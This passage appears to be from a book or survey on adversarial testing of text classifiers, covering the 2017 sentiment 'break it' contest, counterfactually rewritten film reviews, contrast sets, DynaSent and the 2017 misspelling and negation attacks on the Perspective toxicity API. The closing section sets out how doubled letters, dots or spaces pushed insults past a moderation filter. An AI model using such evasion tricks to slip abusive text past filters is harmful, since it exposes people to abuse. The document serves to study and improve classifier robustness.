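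The pair is therefore a poor test of sarcasm. The two systems that got both sentences right could have done so without recognising any irony, simply by giving "dull" a large enough negative weight. Strawman and the bag-of-n-grams program failed even though the sentence contained an openly negative word, probably because the other words together outweighed it. The phrase-based network gave the right answer for the sarcastic version but gave the same answer for the sincere one.

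In a better example of a single word changing the output, the Utrecht team took a sentence about a director who "forges moments of staggering emotional power" and replaced "power" with "pain". They kept the label positive, since a film that causes emotional pain may be very good. Strawman and the bag-of-n-grams program switched to negative. All three convolutional networks labelled both versions correctly, while RNTN labelled both negative. Processing more than one or two words at a time may have helped the convolutional networks here.

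A sentiment classifier can learn to treat neutral words as signs of opinion. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), who built the two Melbourne networks, found that the sentence-based one could treat "the performance is" as strong praise. The phrase is neutral, but it had occurred more often in positive training sentences than in negative ones. The same happened with some names of people and places. *BIBI System Description*, their paper, also describes an edit that used the idiom "on the rocks", meaning in trouble. It suggests that systems might classify the idiom as positive because "rock" is mostly a word of praise in film reviews.

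Li and colleagues exploited this dependence on particular words. Their program learned by trial and error which words to remove from a sentence to do the most damage to the sentence-based network's prediction. A second step replaced those words, for example with synonyms or antonyms, and people then discarded nonsensical results and fixed small grammatical errors. The 521 sentences yielded only 42 usable pairs. These pairs broke the network used to develop them far more often than any other system, so much of what the program had found was specific to that network. The handwritten edits from Ohio State and Utrecht required no access to any particular system and worked about equally well against all six.

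### Two break rates for the same pairs

Mahler and colleagues reported that their 99 pairs broke the systems at a mean rate of 72.6 per cent, but in the organisers' results no system has a rate above 29 per cent.

Part of the gap exists because the organisers pooled the pairs from all four teams, and VTeX's pairs very rarely fooled the systems. VTeX had trained a network to reproduce review sentences, then retrained copies of it on only positive or only negative ones, hoping the copies would rewrite a sentence with a different sentiment. Half of the output contained placeholders for unknown words, and many of the other sentences were unchanged.

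Pooling can't explain the whole gap, because the results that Li and colleagues give for each team put the Ohio State pairs at only 34 to 39 per cent. The likely reason is that the organisers divided the number of broken pairs by the number of sentences, which is twice the number of pairs. None of the papers mentions this, so it is an inference from the scores, but several of them fit it closely:

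- The Ohio State rates for the six systems average 36.3 per cent, exactly half of 72.6.
- The Melbourne pairs broke the sentence-based network at a rate of 39.28 per cent. With 42 pairs that would be 16.5 broken pairs, which is impossible. With 84 sentences it is 33.
- Cho describes the gap of about one percentage point between Strawman and the best system as six cases. That requires a total of nearly 600, which fits the number of sentences but not the number of pairs.

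All the published rates fit a total of 287 pairs, or 574 sentences. The last column of the table below gives the corrected figures on that assumption.

| System | F1 | Published break rate (%) | Inferred share of pairs broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 0.528 | 25.43 | 51 |
| Phrase-based convolutional network | 0.518 | 24.39 | 49 |
| Bag of n-grams | 0.510 | 24.74 | 49 |
| Sentence-based convolutional network | 0.490 | 28.57 | 57 |
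| DCNN | 0.483 | 25.09 | 50 |
| RNTN | 0.457 | 25.96 | 52 |

By the same calculation, the average system broke on 74 per cent of the Utrecht pairs, 73 per cent of the Ohio State pairs, 51 per cent of the Melbourne pairs and 18 per cent of the VTeX pairs. The correction doubles every rate, so the rankings of the systems and teams do not change.

Strawman, which Cho had intended as a naive baseline, had the best F1. The comparison was not quite fair to the networks, so they may still have gained something from their more elaborate treatment of word order and grammar. Mahler and colleagues found that RNTN and DCNN sometimes answered "neutral", which the contest did not allow and always counted as an error. This lowered their F1. It probably also lowered their break rates, because a system that answers "neutral" to both sentences in a pair gets both wrong, and such a pair doesn't count as broken.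 This may partly explain why RNTN had the lowest break rate of all on the Ohio State pairs.

The results give some support to the weaker conclusion that all six systems may have learned much the same cues from the same kind of training data, whatever their design. Li and colleagues had expected RNTN and DCNN to handle changes such as "more than" to "less than" better than their own networks, because those designs should capture more of a sentence's structure, but found that they did not. Ettinger and colleagues also noticed that most of the successful pairs broke several systems at once.

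### What a break rate measures

A system that labelled every sentence at random would break on about half of all pairs, so a rate of 72.6 per cent is worse than guessing. This may seem odd, since the systems did well on the unedited sentences, but the rule for counting breaks explains it. Of the 99 Ohio State pairs, 87 changed the sentiment and 12 kept it. A program that labelled every original correctly and gave each edited sentence the same label as its original would break on all 87 pairs that changed sentiment and none of the other 12, a rate of 88 per cent. The actual systems' rate was closer to this than to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

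None of the 12 pairs with unchanged sentiment broke more than half of the systems, which is consistent with the other results. Together they suggest that the systems mostly kept their answer when a small edit should have reversed it. This is the expected behaviour of a classifier that adds up many cues when only one of them has changed. The systems would not necessarily misread 73 per cent of difficult reviews, because the breakers chose their sentences to cause errors and nearly always aimed to reverse the label.

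Of the Ohio State team's four kinds of edit, pragmatic edits, such as the scare quotes and the praise for the marketing, had the highest break rate, and edits that relied on world knowledge had the lowest. The difference is suggestive at most. Both pairs that used scare quotes broke all six systems, but two pairs are too few to establish a general weakness. Mahler and colleagues ran no significance tests, because all the systems were tested on the same pairs and because they did not know whether their examples were typical of difficult sentences in real reviews. They also struggled to find enough suitable sentences to edit, and two of the other teams produced only about half as many pairs.

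### Doubtful labels and edits that failed

The breakers labelled their own sentences, and the organisers scored the systems against those labels. Ettinger and colleagues later found some of the labels questionable and recommended that any future contest have them checked independently. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil warned that other people might not share their judgements.

Only one pair in the published sample broke all six systems. The original review described a film as a bizarre and sometimes repulsive exercise that was "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace". The Ohio State team changed this to "just willing enough" and labelled the result positive, but every system labelled it negative. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that the systems could not infer the positive effect of "just ... enough", but many readers might also hesitate to call a review positive when it describes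 the film as sometimes repulsive.

The same team treated "This quirky, snarky contemporary fairy tale should have been a family blockbuster" as praise. That reading is correct if the reviewer meant that the film deserved a larger audience. But the sentence could also mean that the film wasted its chances, which is how the Utrecht team understood "could have been" in its own pair.

Some of the edited sentences were also unlikely to come from a reviewer. Mahler and colleagues changed a remark that a director had "not quite brought it off" to say that he "has quite brought it off", and conceded that many people would find this archaic or pretentious. They had tried to make their edits sound like real reviews but could not measure whether they had succeeded. Other edits were not minimal. One turned "a grim excuse for a romantic comedy" into "a grimly compelling horror film", which changes the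 genre and adds a word of praise. If a system breaks on such a pair, one can't tell which change caused it.

Four of the 99 pairs broke none of the six systems. In one, the original was "This is one of the worst movies of the year", and the team added "not" before "one". They labelled both versions negative, presumably because a film that only just avoids being among the worst is still not good, and all six systems agreed. But a system that ignored "not" would have given the same answer. If the team had labelled the second version as faint praise, the same answers would have counted as six breaks.

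In two of the other failures, the sentence was also negative both before and after the edit. One edit changed "Big on slogans, but low on personality" to "Low on personality, but big on slogans". In the fourth failure, the reviewer had written that the less one knew about a film beforehand the better, and that one really should see it. The team removed the recommendation, leaving "The less you know about this movie, the better", and all six systems correctly switched from positive to negative.

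Mahler and colleagues saw that the systems may have interpreted the edited sentences correctly or may have responded to leftover wording such as "worst movies of the year" and "low on personality". They decided that it would have been better to leave such pairs out. The problem extends beyond these four pairs, because a system may correctly label any pair whose sentiment stays the same without responding to the edit. Twenty-seven Ohio State pairs failed to break more than half of the systems: 12 with unchanged sentiment, eight that replaced a word carrying the sentiment, and seven that relied on world knowledge. The last two groups reversed the label, so the systems that got both sentences right must have responded to the change in some way, though a strong weight on the new word could have been enough.

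### Later models

Ettinger and colleagues put the pairs online, but nobody appears to have published a rerun on recent models. All six systems date from before BERT, so their rates are weak evidence about classifiers built since. Similar later tests give an indirect idea of what has changed.

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters and tested them on several sets of deliberately difficult texts. For sentiment, they used two collections of film reviews that people had rewritten. The best accuracy was 94.5 per cent on one and 95.7 per cent on the other, close to what the same models achieved on ordinary reviews. Models for other tasks, such as answering questions about a text, still failed on many of their difficult sets.

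Like the 2017 contest, *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) counts the cases in which a model gets exactly one of two versions of a test item right. The researchers had GPT-4o make small edits to existing items. To address the weakness in the 2017 labels, they had four annotators judge each edited sentence without seeing the original label, and dropped sentences whose sentiment the annotators considered neutral. On sentiment, large language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were more robust overall than fine-tuned versions of BERT and two other small models, and models trained to reason before answering seemed to do better still.

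The edits in *FLUKE* include negation, idioms, misspelling and casual style, but not scare quotes, faint praise or sarcasm. Negation remained difficult in other tasks. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5 got one version right and the other wrong in 7 per cent of the pairs that tested negation, and in no more than 4 per cent of the pairs for any other kind of edit. On tasks that involved following written instructions, the figure for negation was 23 per cent.

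## Reviews rewritten by hand to reverse their sentiment, 2020 and 2021

The systems in the 2017 contest never trained on the edited pairs, so the results could not show whether their design or their training reviews caused their failures. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used such pairs for training in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to rewrite whole film reviews to reverse the verdict, then trained classifiers on the originals and rewrites together. They called the combined collection counterfactually augmented data because each rewrite represents the review the critic might have written with the opposite opinion.

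### How the editors reversed a review

The researchers drew 2,500 reviews from the film website IMDb, half positive and half negative, leaving out the longest. They sent each review to two crowdworkers and asked them to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent, and change nothing unnecessarily. Workers spent about five minutes on each rewrite and earned 65 cents for it. The researchers checked every rewrite, rejected about 2 per cent, and randomly kept one acceptable rewrite per review. This gave 2,440 pairs, with 1,707 for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

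Kaushik and colleagues identified eight common kinds of edit, though they did not count how often each occurred.

| Kind of edit | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a fact into a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | "deep and realistic view" | "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks, then "who are they kidding?" |
| Inserting a modifier | "landscape and setting" | "predictable landscape and setting" |
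| Replacing a modifier | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | adds "or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes" |
| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Changing the perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

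Some of these edits resemble ones that defeated the 2017 systems, but the rewrites often also contain easier clues. In the sarcastic example, the editor also changed "thoroughly captivating" to "thoroughly mind numbing", so a classifier could get the new label right without using the quotation marks. When editors turned a negative review into a positive one, the words they removed most often included "bad", "worst" and "waste", and the words they added included "great", "good" and "best".

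*SALAD* (2025) prints a review that a human editor rewrote to reverse its sentiment. The original is "Long, boring, blasphemous. Never have I been so glad to see ending credits roll." The editor changed "boring, blasphemous" to "fascinating, soulful" and "glad" to "sad". In the second sentence, "glad" expresses dislike and "sad" expresses praise, so that sentence would mislead a classifier that adds up word weights. The two plain adjectives in the first sentence could offset the error.

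When two people edited the same review, they seldom changed the same places. Kaushik and colleagues divided the number of places both had changed by the number either had changed, and got an average of 25.5 per cent. It was 41.6 per cent for the shortest reviews and 16.2 per cent for the longest. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review, but the collection keeps only one reversed version of each.

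### Accuracy on originals and rewrites

The researchers trained five kinds of classifier. The support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes work on a bag of words. The Bi-LSTM is a neural network that processes the words in order, in both directions. The ELMo classifier uses word vectors from a pretrained network, and the fifth is a fine-tuned BERT. Each cell below gives the percentage of original test reviews classified correctly, followed by the percentage of rewrites.

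| Classifier | 1,700 originals in training | 3,400 originals in training | 1,700 originals and their rewrites in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 / 51.0 | 85.1 / 54.3 | 83.7 / 87.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 / 47.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 86.1 / 91.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 / 55.7 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 81.5 / 92.0 |
| ELMo | 81.9 / 66.7 | 82.4 / 61.1 | 85.0 / 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 / 82.2 | 90.2 / 86.1 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

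The edits changed many of the SVM's predictions, though not enough of them. It classified 51 per cent of the rewrites correctly, which is close to chance, but it would have classified only 20 per cent correctly if its predictions had stayed the same.

BERT scored only about five points lower on the rewrites than on the originals, even though it had not trained on any rewrites. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining may have exposed it to text in which the misleading patterns of film reviews did not hold.

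Doubling the number of original reviews in training to 3,400 had little effect on accuracy on rewrites, while adding the same number of rewrites instead raised it sharply. On original reviews, the SVM and BERT trained with rewrites each scored less than two points below the versions trained on 3,400 originals, and the other three classifiers scored higher.

These gains may overstate the benefit, because the same group of editors wrote the training and test rewrites. A BERT model trained to tell rewrites from originals was right 77.3 per cent of the time, so the rewrites have a recognisable style that a classifier could learn. Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the last two columns' classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, where those trained on rewrites did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT rose from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent on Amazon reviews,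 from 85.3 to 89.4 on Yelp and from 79.3 to 82.9 on tweets. The exception was ELMo, which lost 0.7 points on Amazon reviews.

### Word weights before and after

Researchers can see which words an SVM relies on by inspecting its weights. When Kaushik and colleagues trained an SVM on only the original reviews or only the rewritten ones, the words with the largest weights included many that express no opinion. "Romantic", "my", "will" and "has" were associated with positive reviews, and "horror", "script", "minutes" and "effort" with negative ones. When they trained it on both sets, these words no longer predicted sentiment.

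Suppose 100 original reviews contain the word "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. The editors reverse each review's sentiment but keep the genre, so the rewrites contain 70 positive and 30 negative horror reviews. The combined collection has 100 of each, so the word no longer helps predict sentiment. A classifier trained only on the originals learns to associate "horror" with negative reviews, which helps explain why it does badly on the rewrites, where the word appears mostly in positive ones.

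At least one of these irrelevant words, "even", is on Kaushik and colleagues' list of the words that editors most often added and removed, so their statement that editors never changed these words is too strong.

It is also debatable whether a classifier should ignore all such words. Critics who mention the script or count the minutes may well be complaining more often than not, and Pang and colleagues had found similar cues useful, such as the question mark. Kaushik and colleagues also trained classifiers on reviews with the edited passages deleted, which left text compatible with either verdict. An SVM trained on this text still classified 57.8 per cent of full reviews correctly and a Bi-LSTM 60.2 per cent, though BERT did no better than chance. Such weak cues help on more film reviews from the same source but are much less likely to help on reviews of kitchen appliances.

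Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a simple linear model to explain why a classifier would use genre at all when opinion words are available. In terms of film reviews, suppose that the opinion wording determines the label, while genre is correlated with the wording only because both depend on some background factor. A classifier that measures the wording perfectly gives genre a weight of zero. If it measures the wording with some error, genre becomes a useful second clue. When all the other variances and coefficients equal 1, and the error has variance s, the weights are:

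weight of opinion wording = 3 / (3 + 2s)

weight of genre = s / (3 + 2s)

With no error, the weights are 1 and 0. With s = 1, they are 0.6 and 0.2. The researchers argue that a classifier trained on a limited number of texts has a similar error, because it represents the meaning of the wording imperfectly. Rewriting breaks the link between genre and label, so genre stops being useful even when the error remains. The researchers acknowledge that the analogy with real text is speculative.

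They tested it by replacing parts of the training reviews with random words. When they replaced the passages people had marked as deciding the sentiment, an SVM's accuracy fell about 11 per cent on IMDb and about 29 per cent on Yelp. When they replaced the rest of the text instead, accuracy fell about 10 per cent on IMDb but rose 1.5 per cent on Yelp. One would expect this pattern if the rest of the text mainly supplied cues specific to film reviews.

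After training on both versions of the reviews, Naive Bayes classified 91.2 per cent of the rewrites correctly, even though it cannot represent negation. Most of the rewrites can evidently be classified by adding up better-chosen word weights, so the retrained classifiers' results do not show that they can interpret whole sentences. The training improved the two bag-of-words classifiers by replacing irrelevant cues such as "horror" with relevant ones such as "awful", but they still depend just as much on single words. BERT has no comparable list of weights, so the evidence about its cues is indirect.

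The rewrites also have to make up a large enough share of the training data. When the researchers added the 1,700 rewrites to 19,000 ordinary reviews, most of the originals had no rewritten counterpart. Naive Bayes then scored only 48.4 per cent on the rewrites, but BERT improved from 88.3 to 93.9 per cent without losing accuracy on the originals.

### Experts rewrite the same test reviews

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed using rewritten examples only for testing. A contrast set contains one or more slightly changed versions of a test item, usually with a different label. The researchers recommended that a dataset's builders write these versions themselves, without looking at any classifier's answers, because crowdworkers may not know what the dataset should test.

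Three experts rewrote the same 488 film reviews from the test set. In one original, the reviewer had been "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end". The expert changed these phrases to "extremely amused" and "quite happy" but kept the remark that the film got a bad review in the paper. The rewritten review is positive, so the word "bad" is a misleading cue.

BERT classified 93.8 per cent of the originals and 84.2 per cent of the experts' rewrites correctly. It got both versions right in 77.8 per cent of pairs. In nearly all the other pairs it must therefore have got exactly one version right, which would have counted as a break in the 2017 contest. People scored 94.3 per cent on a sample of originals and 93.9 per cent on the corresponding rewrites, so the rewriting had not made the reviews harder to understand.

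That is a much lower break rate than in 2017, when the average system failed on about half of all pairs. Part of the difference must come from the tests, because the 2017 teams edited single sentences to cause errors, while a whole review usually contains several cues that change together.

Gardner and colleagues caution that a contrast set can reveal a classifier's weaknesses but cannot prove it has none, because nobody can write every possible variation. They trained BERT only on ordinary reviews, so their results don't show whether training on the crowd workers' rewrites teaches a classifier something general or only those workers' habits.

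### Sentences written against a live classifier

In *DynaSent* (2020), Potts, Wu and colleagues had crowdworkers try to fool a classifier, whereas Kaushik's editors and Gardner's experts had worked without one. The dataset contains 121,634 sentences from two rounds, with positive, negative and neutral categories.

In the first round, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on existing sentiment datasets and used it to find difficult sentences in Yelp reviews. They drew half their sample from sentences the classifier had labeled positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. They then trained a second classifier on data that included these sentences with new human labels.

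In the second round, workers tried to fool this second classifier. Each worker chose a label, wrote a sentence that fit it, and immediately saw the classifier's prediction. They had up to ten attempts per task. Workers earned 30 cents, plus a 30-cent bonus if other people confirmed that the classifier was wrong. In a pilot, workers who wrote from scratch reused the same tricks, and dozens of their sentences followed the pattern "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". The researchers therefore gave later workers a real Yelp sentence to edit.

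Five people labelled each sentence as positive, negative, mixed or without sentiment. A sentence received a label when at least three people agreed, or at least four for test sentences. If a labeller disagreed with the majority more than 80 per cent of the time, the researchers dropped them and collected new labels. The scores below are averages of the F1 scores for positive, negative and neutral sentences, on a scale of 0 to 100.

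| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 33.3 | 56.8 | 79.7 | 76.6 |
| Second classifier | 81.4 | 33.3 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| Human estimate | 88.0 | 90.0 | not given | not given |

The researchers chose the test sentences so that the classifier under attack would score at chance, so the two scores of 33.3 do not measure how good the classifiers were. Only about 19 per cent of what workers submitted in the second round fooled the classifier they were targeting. The first classifier had less suitable training but did much better on the second round than the targeted one, so much of the difficulty was specific to the targeted classifier.

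Training on the first round's sentences raised the score on that round to 81.4, but scores on ordinary Yelp and Amazon reviews fell. Potts and colleagues attribute the fall to their stricter definition of neutral. That cannot fully explain it, because scores for positive and negative Yelp reviews also fell, by seven and nine points. They had also cut the Yelp training data from 650,000 reviews to 90,000, which may have contributed. They did not train a third classifier on the workers' attacks, unlike Dinan and colleagues, who had done so with an offensive-language filter.

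Potts and colleagues did not sort DynaSent's sentences by whether they were sarcastic or figurative, so the proportion of such sentences is unknown. They clearly expected some sarcasm, since a quiz that workers had to pass included "They did a great job of making me feel unwanted" as a negative sentence that a classifier might call positive. Literal wording could also cause errors. The second classifier labelled "This concept is really cool in name only" positive, but three of the five labellers called it negative.

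### Whether classifiers learn only the edits they see

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) raise the most detailed objection to training on rewrites. They argue that it teaches a classifier to ignore everything the editors left alone, including words that would matter in other texts. Their main example comes from natural language inference, in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence says that two children are eating a pizza. The second says "The two children near the lady are eating something", and an editor makes it a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have made it a contradiction, but training only on the first edit doesn't teach a program to use numbers.

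They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that a classifier trained on rewrites can make larger errors than one trained without them. This happens when the editors change only a small enough part of the evidence that bears on the label. The classifier then treats the evidence they left unchanged as irrelevant, just like "horror" in the film reviews.

Joshi and He sorted rewritten natural language inference examples by the kind of edit and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples of one kind at a time. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary examples. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3 per cent on new insertions, while the comparison model scored 74.9. On edits that involved negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0 per cent and the comparison model scored 69.3. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, carried over better to other kinds of edit.

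Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had already found that RoBERTa trained on 8,300 examples from the full rewritten inference set did no better on text from other sources than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. The model trained on rewrites did worse on a test that added the harmless phrase "and false is not true" to each sentence, perhaps because the rewrites had strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction. The rewritten set was also less varied, with about 30 per cent fewer distinct four-word sequences. Huang and colleagues cite a similar result by Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal on answering questions about a text, where rewriting was worthwhile only if it cost less than collecting new examples.

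These failures concern inference and question answering, and the results for sentiment are better. Kaushik and colleagues found that training on rewritten data gave better results on other kinds of text than training on the same amount of ordinary data. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) found that models trained with rewrites to detect sentiment, sexism and hate speech did better on text from new sources, with mixed results on text from the original source. *CREST* (2023) reports that human rewrites of IMDb reviews improved accuracy on every outside collection it tested.

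A likely reason for the difference is that sentiment depends heavily on a limited set of opinion words, many of which appear in even a couple of thousand rewrites, while in inference almost any word can decide the answer. If this is the reason, the success on sentiment does not answer Joshi and He's objection. Film reviewers also express opinions through "less", "hardly" and "could have been", and a classifier trained on edits that mostly swap adjectives might learn little about such words. None of these studies tested sentiment classifiers on kinds of edit missing from their training data.

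Rewriting by hand also adds more work for sentiment than for other tasks. An ordinary film review usually comes with a star rating, so nobody has to label it, while each rewrite takes a person about five minutes.

Joshi and He do see a use for rewriting. The words that editors changed were reliable cues, and accuracy on text from other sources improved when the researchers included more kinds of edit in a training set of fixed size. They recommend asking editors for more varied changes. Huang and colleagues still consider rewrites valuable as test material.

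### Language models as editors

Programs can also write the edits, which is one way to get more variety. In the 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues tried programs that reverse a review's sentiment. Classifiers trained on human rewrites were more accurate than those trained on the programs' output, by 1.9 to 9.5 per cent for BERT on Yelp. Later programs did better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports larger gains from machine rewrites that change the text freely than from minimal edits. *CREST* reports that adding a small number of valid machine rewrites, equal to 4 per cent of the IMDb training set, helped more than adding human ones. Adding far more of them lowered accuracy on outside collections again, at least up to a point.

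Machine rewrites can also fail to reverse the sentiment. *SALAD* includes an example in which an automatic method called CORE rewrote the review whose author was glad to see the credits. In the new version, the writer hates the film and is tired of watching it, so the review is still negative, and hardly anything of the original remains.

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues argued against automatic rewriting, saying that a program usually has to be able to do a task before it can reliably change a text's label. By that reasoning, the recent use of large language models as editors is indirect evidence of progress. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 3,000 edited inference examples, and people who checked a tenth of them judged the quality consistently high. *iFlip* (2026) uses open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters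 to reverse labels, including those of IMDb reviews. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has ten language models edit film reviews to explain their own labels, and compares the edits with the passages people had marked as important.

However, writing a reversal is an easier test for a model than classifying someone else's, because the model can use the plainest words. The 2023 result of Gupta and colleagues is still the more relevant evidence. Their best fine-tuned models classified human rewrites of film reviews about as accurately as ordinary reviews. Those rewrites had been public for several years by then, so the pretraining data for some of the models may have included them.

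## Misspelled and negated insults against the Perspective API, 2017

People who post insults, unlike film reviewers, have a reason to look for wording that a classifier will misread. On 23 February 2017, Google and Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, launched a toxicity classifier called the Perspective API. Its demonstration website let anyone type in a phrase and see its toxicity score. The next day, researchers at the University of Washington lowered the scores of nine insulting phrases to the level of harmless ones by changing a few characters.

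### How Perspective learned to score comments

An API lets one program query another. A website sent a comment to Perspective and received a toxicity score, which the demonstration displayed as a percentage. Nieman Lab reports that Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion". The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia were the first to try it.

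Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, reports that New York Times moderators reviewed an average of 11,000 comments a day and that the newspaper allowed comments on only about 10 per cent of its articles. Google wanted Perspective to help moderators sort comments faster. Roberts (2017), in *Check Out Alphabet’s New Tool to Weed Out the ‘Toxic’ Abuse*, describes another use, in which a publisher or reader picks a threshold and the site hides every comment that scores above it. When Perspective wrongly scores a comment as toxic, a newspaper's moderator loses a few seconds, but a site that filters automatically hides the comment.

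Google's announcement says that Perspective learned from hundreds of thousands of human-labelled comments. A month earlier, Fortune (2017) had mentioned millions of comments from the New York Times and Wikipedia, a figure that may include unlabelled ones. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) adds that panels of ten people rated the comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy".

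*Ex Machina* (2016), by Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon of the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, describes a similar process in more detail. The researchers had at least ten crowdworkers judge whether each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages contained a personal attack. In a random sample, only 0.9 per cent did, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. If seven of ten crowdworkers called a comment an attack, the most accurate classifiers were trained to predict 0.7 for it instead of a plain yes. Such a classifier's score estimates the share of people who would call a comment an attack, not how badly it would hurt anyone.

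Wulczyn and colleagues also compared classifiers that used whole words with classifiers that used character n-grams, which are short runs of letters. The three-letter runs in "idiot" are "idi", "dio" and "iot". The misspelling "idiiot" still contains "idi" and "iot", so a classifier that has learned weights for those runs can recognise part of the insult. Character n-grams did better in every comparison, and the researchers suspected this was because commenters often vary the spelling of swear words.

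The best classifier's area under the curve (AUC) rose only from 96.2 with words to 96.6 with characters. AUC is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless comment, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. If disguised insults are rare in a collection of ordinary comments, recognising them does little to raise the AUC. Recognising them matters far more once people are trying to get past the filter.

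### Nine phrases with two kinds of change

Perspective's website offered sample comments about climate change, Brexit and the US election. Hosseini and colleagues took nine that scored between 79 and 91 per cent for toxicity. They could only submit text and read the score. In one test, they doubled or swapped letters in the insulting words or inserted dots or spaces. In the other, they left those words intact and negated the phrases, usually by adding "not".

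| Insulting part of the phrase | Original (%) | Altered spelling (%) | Negated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you're an idiot" | 84 | 20 | 73 |
| "They're stupid" | 86 | 2 | 74 |
| "liberal idiots who are uneducated" | 90 | 15 | 83 |
| "idiots. backward thinking people" | 80 | 17 | 74 |
| "stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91 | 11 | 84 |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89 | 17 | 83 |
| "they are idiots" | 90 | 12 | 81 |
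| "is a moron" | 80 | 13 | 65 |
| "Screw you" | 79 | 17 | 68 |
| Mean | 85 | 14 | 76 |

The phrase in the top row calls people who think differently about climate change idiots. Changing the spelling to "idiiot" lowered its score from 84 to 20 per cent, while changing the wording to "not an idiot" lowered it only to 73. The other phrases followed the same pattern, and the highest score after a change of spelling was far below the lowest score after a negation.

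For both the misspelled and the negated insults, the score depended mostly on whether the insulting word was there, rather than on whether the sentence was an insult. Either result alone would have a fairly innocent explanation, but neither explanation fits both. A program could interpret familiar words correctly and still miss "idiiot" because that spelling was absent from its training data, but it should then have given a low score to "not an idiot", in which every word is common. A program could also be designed to give a high score to any sentence that mentions an insult, because such sentences often lead to quarrels, but it should then have given "idiiot" a high score too.

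The toy filter's formula from the opening chapter puts the two changes on a common scale by converting each score back into a sum, z. The original score of 84 per cent corresponds to a z of 1.7. The misspelling lowered z by 3.0, and the negation lowered it by only 0.7. To cancel the insult, "not" would have had to lower z by about as much as the misspelling did. Perspective's program was more complicated than the toy filter, so these numbers only compare the sizes of the changes and do not show how Perspective arrived at its scores.

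Hosseini and colleagues made two more observations that suggest Perspective looked up words separately from their sentences. It gave most misspelled and random words the same score, 34 per cent, as expected if it ignored unfamiliar strings, as the toy filter does, or replaced them all with the same placeholder. A misspelling that lowered the score of one phrase was also likely to lower the scores of others.

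These observations are a little surprising, because Jigsaw's researchers had published the advantage of character n-grams four months earlier. A classifier that used character n-grams would probably still have rated "idiiot" as somewhat toxic. The demonstration may have used a word-based classifier, but outsiders had no way to check.

### What "not" did to other sentences

All nine scores fell when the researchers negated the phrases, which might suggest that Perspective partly handled negation. On the same day, MIT Technology Review's *It’s Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet’s Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017) tested sentences that become worse when "not" is added.

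| Sentence | Without "not" (%) | With "not" (%) | Fall in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Few Muslims are a terrorist threat" | 79 | 60 | 0.9 |
| "Hitler was an anti-Semite" | 70 | 53 | 0.7 |
| "Jews are human" | 72 | 64 | 0.4 |

Adding "not" to these sentences should have raised their scores. "Jews are not human" is plainly hateful, and "Few Muslims are not a terrorist threat" accuses most Muslims of being one. Yet the scores fell by roughly as much as they had for the insults, where a single negation lowered z by between 0.5 and 0.8. The word "not" apparently lowered any sentence's score slightly, whatever it negated. These three pairs are better evidence about negation than the nine phrases, because partial understanding can't explain why their scores fell.

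In the fourth phrase of the earlier table, Hosseini and colleagues added "not" four times and removed it once, but z fell by only 0.3. A program that simply added up word weights would have deducted a fixed amount for each "not", so z would have fallen much more. Perspective may have taken some account of word order or repetition without learning how negation changes meaning.

Perspective's scores also depended on individual words in sentences without negation. In MIT Technology Review's tests, "Rape" alone scored 77 per cent and "Rape is a horrible crime" scored 81 per cent. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018) describes an apology on Twitter that Perspective scored at 0.77, and suggests that the word "suck" was partly responsible.

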